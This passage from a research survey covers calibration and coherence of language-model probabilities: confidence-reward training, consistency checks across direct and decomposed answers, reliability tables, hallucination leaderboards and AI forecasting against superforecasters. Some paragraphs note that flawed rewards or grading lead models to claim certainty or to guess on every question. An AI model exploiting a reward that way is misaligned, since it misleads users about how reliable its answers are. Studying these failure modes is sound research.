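The best confidence to state is therefore *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². This reward is larger for answers that are more likely to be correct, so the model should also give its best answer. Damani and colleagues prove that other scoring rules work too if their penalties are bounded and correctness has enough weight. The log score doesn't work because its penalties are unbounded. If the best available answer has a 0.5 chance of being correct, giving it with 0.5 confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

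*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) interprets the reward in terms of value to users who each accept an answer only if its confidence reaches their own threshold *t*. An accepted answer is worth 1 − *t* if it is right and −*t* if it is wrong, and a rejected answer is worth nothing. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the value to users is *cq* − *q*²/2, which is half the reward. So training on this reward makes the model useful to both cautious and less cautious users.

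### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that some uncertainty was unavoidable. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other collections covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

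| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other collections | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer. The new reward nearly eliminated this error with almost no loss of accuracy.

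The model's confidence still did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones very well. Its Brier score on similar questions was 0.21, while giving every answer a confidence of 0.62 would have scored about 0.24. So most of the improvement in calibration could have come from learning the overall success rate, as with the spam filter that assigns 0.6 to every message.

On the other collections, confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average. This was the best result of any method tested, but Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error is often high in absolute terms. Training on mathematics problems gave similar results. The new reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 elsewhere, although accuracy elsewhere was slightly lower, at 50.9% instead of 52.5%.

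The model also learned to write a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When the researchers told it to skip this analysis, its calibration error on similar questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses became less than half as long. The model trained only for correctness hardly improved when asked to write such an analysis, and its error was still 0.34. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward rather than the analysis.

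### Confidence values that training never tries

Several 2026 papers build on this method and show where it can fail. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at once, each with its own confidence. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.01 on medical diagnosis. On questions with missing paragraphs it was 0.31, worse than the 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, which would mean that one of the answers had to be right, but fewer than 30% of the sets contained the right answer.

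In principle, the reward should have corrected this, because lower confidences would have received a higher reward. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from the confidence values the model happens to produce. If the model never writes three confidences that add up to 0.3, it never gets the higher reward for doing so. GFlowNets have the same problem with explanations they never propose.

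Improving accuracy can also conflict with improving calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that if a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher on correct answers, the change that most improves accuracy works against the change that most improves calibration. The paper proposes training the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. *RL-ARC* (2026) takes a different approach, which also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

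Other researchers have changed the reward itself, which is risky. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that two recent alternatives are not proper scoring rules, so they do not necessarily encourage calibration. One of them uses the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Without the smoothing, if an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct and the model states confidence *q*, the expected absolute difference is 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* = 0.7 − 0.4*q*. This is smallest at *q* = 1, so the model does best by claiming to be certain.

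### Good probabilities and good decisions

Sun and colleagues combined the two approaches by rewarding Qwen3-8B with 1 − (*q* − *p*\*)² for stating a probability *q* on tasks with a known posterior probability *p*\*. The tasks were to estimate probabilities from tables, to forecast hail using an expert-built model with 56 variables, and to assess the chance of a respiratory infection from clinical notes. Qwen3-8B also had to make decisions, such as whether to issue a hail warning, given the losses from a false alarm and from a missed storm.

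Training on probabilities made the probabilities more accurate, but the decisions improved much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. Training on decisions improved the decisions and left the probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. Training on both improved the probabilities and the decisions. But when the model had learned to base its decision on a probability it had just stated, much of the gain disappeared in conversations where the researchers asked only for the decision.

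Qiu and colleagues, whose method trains a model on recommendations, also asked their models to rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, and used the Bayesian Assistant's rule to turn those ratings into recommendations. For Gemma and Llama, the resulting recommendations were right 72% of the time, almost as often as the models' direct recommendations. For Qwen, they were right only 36% of the time, compared with 68% for its direct recommendations. A user who asked Qwen what it had learned about the traveller would therefore get an almost useless answer. Training Gemma on statements about preferences as well as on conversations brought the accuracy of both kinds of recommendation close to 80%.

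### What a separate layer still offers

Speed is the main advantage of training the network to answer directly. A trained model recommends a flight in a few words, and Damani and colleagues' model used about 250 tokens for its reasoning, answer and confidence. Training each flight-recommendation model took about an hour on four graphics processors. The averaging method in *Large Language Bayes*, by contrast, must repeat its long calculation for each new problem.

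However, people can read and change the explicit assistant's assumptions, which are that all 624 travellers are equally common and that they never make mistakes. A travel company whose customers mostly want cheap flights could change the first assumption in one line of code. To make the same change to the trained network, the company would have to generate new conversations and retrain it, and users could not tell from the network's answers which assumptions went into it.

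Some of this matters less if a model's stated probabilities reliably predict how it will act. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases, in settings such as screening for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, predicted most of the answers well, and stated probabilities were fairly good measures of that number. A doctor could thus learn from the stated probability roughly what the model would recommend, but not which symptoms or background rates the probability depends on.

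The reward for confidence also requires an answer that somebody can check. It can teach a model how often its answers to trivia questions are right, but it cannot directly train probabilities for latent variables, such as whether a company is hiding a defect.

Qiu and colleagues agree that explicit methods are easier to interpret and may be more robust, but they argue that training is most useful where nobody can write down the structure of the problem, as in web shopping. They had no exact Bayesian assistant for shopping, so they could measure how often the trained models picked the right product but not how close the models' probabilities were to the Bayesian ones.

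## Testing whether direct answers agree with step-by-step answers

For most questions, researchers have no exact Bayesian program to compute the right probability. They can still check whether a model's probabilities are coherent, for example by comparing the answer it gives directly with the one it reaches by breaking the same question into steps.

### Earlier consistency checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checks of this kind for questions that people cannot grade. In one of their examples, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

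The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. The sum of GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 was prompted to write out the opposite question and answer both together, these failures fell to 2.9%. But large differences between its answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3% of cases.

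Some errors cancel out in one check and show up in another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

The sums were furthest from zero when they had more plus terms than minus terms. People's answers show the same pattern, which a pull towards 0.5 would produce. Suppose the three coherent probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and a model moves each one a fifth of the way towards 0.5. It then reports 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the sum is 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10 instead of 0. A negation check would not detect this error, because the model would give *A* 0.34 and its negation 0.66, which still add up to 1.

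In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts against ten rules, including the law of total probability, which is the formula behind the decomposed answer. To compare violations of different rules, they calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, violated the law of total probability by more than a small tolerance in almost half of the tests.

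Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones, but the relationship depended on which consistency rule was tested. The correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another for the rule that the probability of *A* times the probability of *B* given *A* equals the probability of both, but only 0.20 and −0.11 for the law of total probability. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to obey particular rules, which made them more consistent with those rules but not reliably more accurate. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. But the proof doesn't identify which one, and many coherent sets are further from the truth. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and total probability.

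Measured consistency also depends on how researchers obtain a model's probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, with the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B. On negation, Jev's violation score was 0.064. Qwen's was 0.122 when it stated its probabilities in words and 0.293 when the researchers took them from its probabilities for the first token of the answer. Jev still failed other checks, and its probabilities for three mutually exclusive possibilities added up to about 0.14 too much.

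### Measuring the gap

Exact coherence is too strict a standard to be informative, so it is more useful to measure the size of the disagreement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested pairs of statements against four inequalities with a tolerance of 0.00000001. No more than 0.206% of pairs passed for any model in any subject area.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured it with a quantity called the residual, which is the log-odds of the direct answer *P* minus the log-odds of the decomposed answer *D*:

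$$r = \log\frac{P}{1-P} - \log\frac{D}{1-D}$$

In the earlier example of a train cancellation, the direct answer was 0.55 and the decomposed answer was 0.41. Their log-odds are 0.20 and −0.36, so the residual is 0.56, which is positive because the direct answer is higher. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points. For small probabilities, the same residual is a much smaller gap, since going from 1% to 2% changes the log-odds about as much as going from 33% to 50%.

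### Questions with a hidden cause

Each of Potash's questions depends on a latent variable that the model has to infer from records. In one example, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The prompt includes the sources' track records and the information that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. Given this information, the probability that the plant will close is 0.307.

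The latent variable is whether one source, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful. The probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant then has a 0.114 chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the decomposed answer is

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asks for the direct answer, the two probabilities for the *Gazette* and the two conditional probabilities in five separate calls, so the model can't adjust one answer to match another.

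In a second family of questions, the model diagnoses a machine from an inspection log, with three possible faults as the latent variable. In the third, it predicts the effect of an intervention from a table of counts. The fourth uses claims made up of several linked statements, with invented names so that the model can't answer from memory. Every family except the third has one version that states all the probabilities and another that uses words such as "usually". Potash generated all the questions from known numbers, so even the verbal versions have exact right answers.

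The main comparison used 95 items, 90 with an inferred latent variable and five about interventions. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table shows the results for the 90 latent-variable items. The mean residual does not show whether the direct answer was higher or lower.

| Model | Mean residual | Mean gap, percentage points | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
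|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

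The difference between the top two models is small enough to be due to chance. Both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

When the prompt gave all the numbers for a question about sources or faults, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. The linked claims were much harder, especially when the prompt described the sources only in words, where the mean residual was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The same models had residuals of only 0.08 and 0.11 on fault diagnosis in words, so turning words into numbers can't be the whole difficulty.

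On questions about interventions, the models' direct and step-by-step answers agreed almost perfectly, with one exception. In a table of 300 batteries, slow charging was more common on one of two production lines, and the lines also differed in quality. DeepSeek had to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. It confused intervening with observing and answered 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its component probabilities were all correct, and combining them gives the right answer, 0.605.

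### Unstable answers and lasting contradictions

Some of the residual is noise from the wording of the question. Potash therefore asked a subset of the questions in three ways, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…". If the three residuals for one question are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero, so the model is unstable across wordings, and averaging its answers over several wordings would help. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the direct and step-by-step answers contradict each other whatever the wording.

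To estimate the lasting part, Potash averages the three residuals for each question, squares this average, and takes the mean over all the questions. Even a coherent model would have some noise left in an average of three, so the formula subtracts it:

$$(\text{persistent residual})^2 = \text{mean of } \bar r^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

Here *r̄* is a question's average residual and σ² is the variance between wordings. DeepSeek was almost exactly consistent on most questions and far off on a few. Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps, which helps explain why DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual.

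GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's comes mostly from instability, while Gemini's contradictions tend to persist when questions are reworded. The interval for the persistent residual excludes zero for Gemini, DeepSeek, Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol, although GPT-6.1 Sol's residual is small. These models' direct answers are higher than their decomposed answers on some questions and lower on others, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not fix the problem.

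A simple correction may work better for some other inconsistencies. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision as a probability threshold of 33%, as a rule that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet with equivalent odds. Less capable models often responded differently to these descriptions, but some of their responses still seemed to depend on a single underlying number, as if each description used a different scale.

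The models Potash tested were not more coherent when they reasoned more. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but the models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that led to longer reasoning did not produce more or less coherent answers, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.13 and intervals that all include zero. But each model ran at only one effort setting, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the same model were set to reason for much longer.

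The *Martingale Score* tests the reasoning itself by comparing a model's probabilities before and after it. *Martingale Score* (2025) explains that when a Bayesian starts at a given probability, their later probabilities must average to that same value. Suppose a model starts at 0.7 on many questions and ends at 0.8 on average. This rise was predictable, so the model should have started at 0.8. The score measures how well the starting probability predicts the change, and it can be computed without the correct answers.

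### Disagreement warns of errors

Incoherent answers also tended to be less accurate, which the study could check because Potash's questions have known answers. Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for residuals above 0.5 in absolute value as for those of at most 0.1.

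The relationship between disagreement and error is partly arithmetic. If the direct and step-by-step answers are 1 apart in log-odds, at least one of them must be 0.5 or more from the truth. Disagreement is still a useful warning, because a user can measure it without knowing the right answer and then withhold the result or ask a person to check it.

### The decomposed answer is sometimes worse

A user cannot tell from the residual which of the two answers to trust. The next table covers only the comparisons with a residual above 0.5 or below -0.5. Its errors are average distances from the truth in log-odds.

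| Model | Comparisons | Error of direct answer | Error of decomposed answer | Decomposed answer nearer the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had only four such cases and GPT-6.1 Sol only two, too few to judge. The decomposed answer was usually better for Gemini but usually worse for DeepSeek and Haiku, so always choosing it would have made DeepSeek's and Haiku's answers less accurate.

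These numbers are small. If both answers were equally likely to be nearer the truth, a result at least as one-sided as Haiku's would occur about 1% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini's and 23% for DeepSeek's. Only Haiku's result is hard to attribute to chance. There is also little sign that decomposition helps in general. Over all 130 comparisons, including the coherent ones, the decomposed answer was nearer the truth 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Decomposition reduced the average error noticeably only for Gemini, from 0.73 to 0.66.

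The textile plant example shows how explicit reasoning can make an answer worse. Suppose a model's direct answer of 0.307 is correct, and so are its two conditional probabilities, but it puts the probability that the *Gazette* is careful at 0.8 instead of 0.258. The decomposed answer is then 0.8 × 0.114 + 0.2 × 0.374, or about 0.17. DeepSeek's mistakes on incoherent questions were mostly of this kind. Its probabilities for the latent variables had an average error of 1.06, compared with 0.63 for its conditional probabilities.

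Scientist AI still lacks a rule for choosing between direct and step-by-step answers when they disagree. Potash's results suggest that the right choice depends on the model, so developers would have to learn it from questions with known answers. They might not need such a rule if training removed most of the disagreements, as Bengio and colleagues intend. None of the seven models had such training, so their results don't test Scientist AI but do give a baseline for it.

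Potash also chose the latent variables, whereas in Scientist AI the Explainer would propose them. Depending on how good the Explainer is, its variables might be easier or harder to judge than the reliability of an invented newspaper. The selected questions also had right answers between 10% and 90%, so the test doesn't measure coherence on the very small risks that a safety guardrail has to estimate. The models ran at different levels of reasoning effort, with Grok at low, GLM and DeepSeek at high, and the others at medium. The estimates of persistent incoherence come from just 57 items.

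### Does "X is true" mean more than "someone said X"?

A Predictor could pass all these numerical checks and still misinterpret its sentences. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose tests of meaning. Suppose the operator of a bridge has announced that it can carry a 40-tonne lorry, and the evidence as a whole gives this claim a probability of 0.30. A Predictor that matched the posterior and understood the sentences would answer as follows:

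| Test | Statement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry" | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase | "A lorry weighing 40 tonnes is not too heavy for the bridge" | 0.30 |
| Contradiction | "The bridge cannot carry a 40-tonne lorry" | 0.70 |
| Entailment | "The bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry" | At least 0.30 |
| Reported claim | "The operator said that the bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry" | Close to 1 |

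Suppose a Predictor has learned to interpret factual sentences as reports of what operators say. It might give the first four statements probabilities of 0.97, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.98. These are consistent, so it passes the tests of paraphrase, contradiction and entailment. We see the problem only when we compare the original statement with the reported claim and find that both have a probability close to 1.

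Even that comparison needs some outside knowledge. The rules of probability don't require the two numbers to differ, because operators are often right. A tester could add to the context that most of this operator's earlier claims were false. The probability that the operator made the announcement should then stay close to 1, while the probability that the bridge can carry the lorry should fall. Potash's questions about sources test a similar ability, but the prompts explain how sources work, whereas a Predictor would have to learn that from its data.

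Bengio and colleagues also suggest testing the Predictor on subjects where nearly all the training data are claims, because it would have had little direct training on facts in those subjects.

The test sentences can be faulty. "Before 2035" and "by the end of 2035" differ by a year, so a good model should give them different probabilities, but a test could mistakenly treat them as paraphrases. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand, and Paleka and colleagues had a language model reject faulty sets of questions. These checks matter more as models improve, because faulty questions then cause a larger share of the apparent failures.

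### Fully coherent and still wrong

Suppose a manufacturer says that a pump has no defects. A model estimates a 0.95 probability that the manufacturer is careful. It puts the chance that the pump has no defects at 0.98 if the manufacturer is careful and 0.50 if not. The step-by-step answer is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 0.96. The model passes every coherence check, because its direct answer is also 0.96, it puts the chance of a defect at 0.04, and its answers don't change when someone rewords the question.

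But suppose that only one in five manufacturers like this one is careful. Then the right answer is 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.50, or about 0.60. Asking the model more questions about this pump would only produce more answers that agree with 0.96. To find the mistake, somebody has to check the manufacturers' records.

Potash's results include milder cases of this. GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers nearly matched in 94 of the 130 comparisons, but its direct answers in those cases were still wrong by an average of 0.25 in log-odds, or about six percentage points near 50%. The models' errors were much larger when the prompt used words instead of numbers. For direct answers, the average error was 0.69 with words and 0.09 with numbers. Some of that error is unavoidable, because a model that takes "usually" to mean 70% when the hidden figure is 85% can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer.

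## Testing answers against known facts, later events and simulated data

Checking manufacturers' records was the only way to discover that the pump's probability of 0.96 was wrong, because it was coherent. Researchers can test answers against three outside standards of this kind: known facts, events that happen after the forecast, and simulated data whose hidden values they chose.

### A reliability table

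Suppose a model answers 1,000 quiz questions and assigns each answer a probability of being right. We sort the answers into ten groups by this probability and count the right answers in each group.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.15 | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
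| 0.45 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 26 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 99 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 146 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group counted in proportion to its size. With *n_g* for the number of answers in group *g* and *N* for the total,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\big|\,\text{average confidence}_g - \text{share right}_g\,\big|$$

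The calibration error here is 0.087. Damani and colleagues reported this error for their trained models. The bottom row, where the gap is 0.15, matters more to a user who acts only on answers with confidence above 90%.

The same table shows how much a better choice of probabilities could gain. If every answer has its group's average confidence, the model's Brier score is 0.201. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a formula that dates from 1973 to split such a score into three parts:

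$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{0.010}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{0.246}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap. Resolution measures how much the groups' shares of right answers differ from the overall share, 56.2%. Uncertainty is the score the system would get by giving every answer a confidence of 56.2%. Perfect recalibration would remove the reliability term, 0.010, and leave a score of 0.191. To improve further, the system would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better or answer more questions correctly.

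### How grouping and chance distort the error

If all 1,000 answers are put in a single group, the average confidence is 0.627 and the share right is 0.562, so the calibration error falls to 0.065. It falls only because the model's underconfidence on the weak answers cancels some of its overconfidence on the strong ones. The two can cancel completely. For example, if half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.6 and are always right, and the other half have a confidence of 0.8 and are right 40% of the time, the calibration error is zero with a single group but 0.4 with a separate group for each confidence level.

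Using many small groups causes the opposite problem, because chance alone produces gaps. A perfectly calibrated model with 100 answers, ten in each of the ten groups above, will have a measured error of about 0.10 on average, which is larger than the error in the table. With 10,000 answers, the measured error would be about 0.01. If every answer has its own group, a calibrated model that always states 0.7 gets an error of 0.42, since the gap is 0.3 for each correct answer and 0.7 for each wrong one.

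A calibration error is hard to interpret unless you know how many answers were tested and how they were grouped. A sensible check is to simulate a perfectly calibrated model with the same stated probabilities and measure the error it gets by chance.

### Answering less to err less

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. For the model in the table, different thresholds give these results:

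| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Right | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 562 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 700 | 489 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 550 | 405 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 20% |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes 398 wrong answers but also 402 right ones. Recalibration that kept the answers in the same order would not improve this trade-off, because it would change only the threshold value at which the same answers are removed.

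The numbers matter when someone has to choose a threshold for accepting answers. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, accepting an answer gains points on average when its probability of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 9, the threshold is 0.9. A user who trusted this model's confidence would accept the answers in the bottom group, but only 80% of those are right, so the user would lose an average of 1 point per answer.

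### Guessing rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes how often models guess when they don't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions. The current version has 3,000, according to the firm's methodology. In October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so earlier rates are not directly comparable with later ones.

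Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. At the low end of the leaderboard for its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort have rates of 4%.

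These figures don't show that Astra is unreliable or that Argon is well calibrated. Astra had the second-highest factual accuracy of any model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest, at 79%, with a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, out of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, so its guessing rate was about 57%, close to Astra's. The third-lowest guessing rate, 8%, belongs to a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

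The denominator explains much of this. Imagine two models that each face 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, seldom declines | 950 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 3% |
| Knows little, usually declines | 50 | 38 | 912 | 4% | 43% |

Most users would be better off with the model that has the 60% rate.

The rate also ignores stated probabilities, so it can't measure calibration. A model that answered every question would have a rate of 100%, but it would be perfectly calibrated if 30% of the answers it gave with a confidence of 0.3 were right, and likewise at every other confidence level. A model with a rate of 4% might give 99% confidence to every answer, regardless of how many were right. The rate measures a model's policy on when to answer, and grading affects that policy. Artificial Analysis (2025) points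 out that tests that don't penalize wrong answers give developers a reason to train models to attempt every question. Even under the firm's own net score, a guess raises the expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Another of the firm's tests does use probabilities. It covers models that pick from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. In the Artificial Analysis Decision Score, a question earns

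$$50 \times \big(1 + c - (p - c)^2\big)$$

where *p* is the probability of the chosen option and *c* is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. A right answer at 0.9 earns 99.5 points and a wrong one 9.5, while at 0.5 they earn 87.5 and 37.5. Apart from the scale, this is the reward that Damani and colleagues used in training. It combines accuracy and calibration in one number, so somebody who wants to know which of them went wrong still needs a reliability table.

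Another weakness of tests on known facts is that the answers may have been in the training data. Artificial Analysis keeps many of its questions private to prevent this. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so publishing some of the questions hadn't given models an obvious advantage.

### Asking about events that haven't happened

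ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models questions that haven't been resolved yet, so they can't have memorized the answers, and scores their forecasts when the results come in. According to Epoch AI, it uses two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast things like election results. Dataset questions are generated automatically from databases, for example whether a share price will be higher in a month.

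ForecastBench reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier). Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. ForecastBench also adjusts for question difficulty.

Waiting for events is slow, so many researchers test systems on past questions and try to hide what happened next. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming to beat the best human forecasters used this method. A web search can reveal the answer by turning up a later article. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used questions from after the models' training data ended and added four safeguards. The search engine returned only pages dated before the forecast, a language model discarded results that revealed later information, the data tools stopped at the forecast date, and the system blocked the sites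 that settle the questions.

A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the results that got through. If the leaks are independent, a forecast that drew on 40 results would have a 45% chance of including at least one leak. Most such leaks probably don't settle the question. Live questions avoid this problem, but AI systems could still copy human forecasts, so the forecasting platform Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from them in its spring 2026 tournament.

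### Models and human forecasters

By July 2026, several AI systems on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first. On market questions, it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. Superforecasters had been ahead on these questions as recently as spring 2026, when Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported their Brier score as about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI (lower is better).

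This comparison is weaker than a direct test because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on other questions, and a statistical adjustment connects their results to those of today's models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with a fixed set of past forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the institute also lists this caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026. There is also little human data on market questions, the harder kind. *The copier line* counts 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, which carry as much weight in the overall score as their 521 dataset questions.

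In a Metaculus comparison on 99 questions, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems by 1.25 points (95% interval −2.37 to 4.87). The professionals had won the previous comparison, in 2025, by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual AI system, so combining forecasts seems to have helped the AI systems more than the professionals.

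The leading systems see the current market price before they forecast on market questions, so part of their accuracy comes from the market. In Murphy's tests on past questions, repeating that price scored 81.5 on the Brier Index, compared with 82.0 for an earlier Cassi system and 83.8 for Murphy's own. Neither difference was statistically significant. A high score on these questions is therefore only modest evidence that a model can produce good probabilities without a crowd's forecast to start from.

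### Correcting probabilities after the fact

All of these scores mix calibration with knowledge. A common way to improve calibration alone is Platt scaling, which learns two numbers, *a* and *b*, from past forecasts and their outcomes, and then adjusts each new probability *p*:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, a stated 0.9 becomes 0.75. If *a* is positive, forecasts stay in the same order.

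*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) shows that Platt scaling improved the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, much more than its Brier score. The calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.034, below the human baseline of 0.055. The Brier score fell only from 0.146 to 0.129, compared with 0.061 for humans. The corrected model was better calibrated than people but still a much worse forecaster, because it was less able to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

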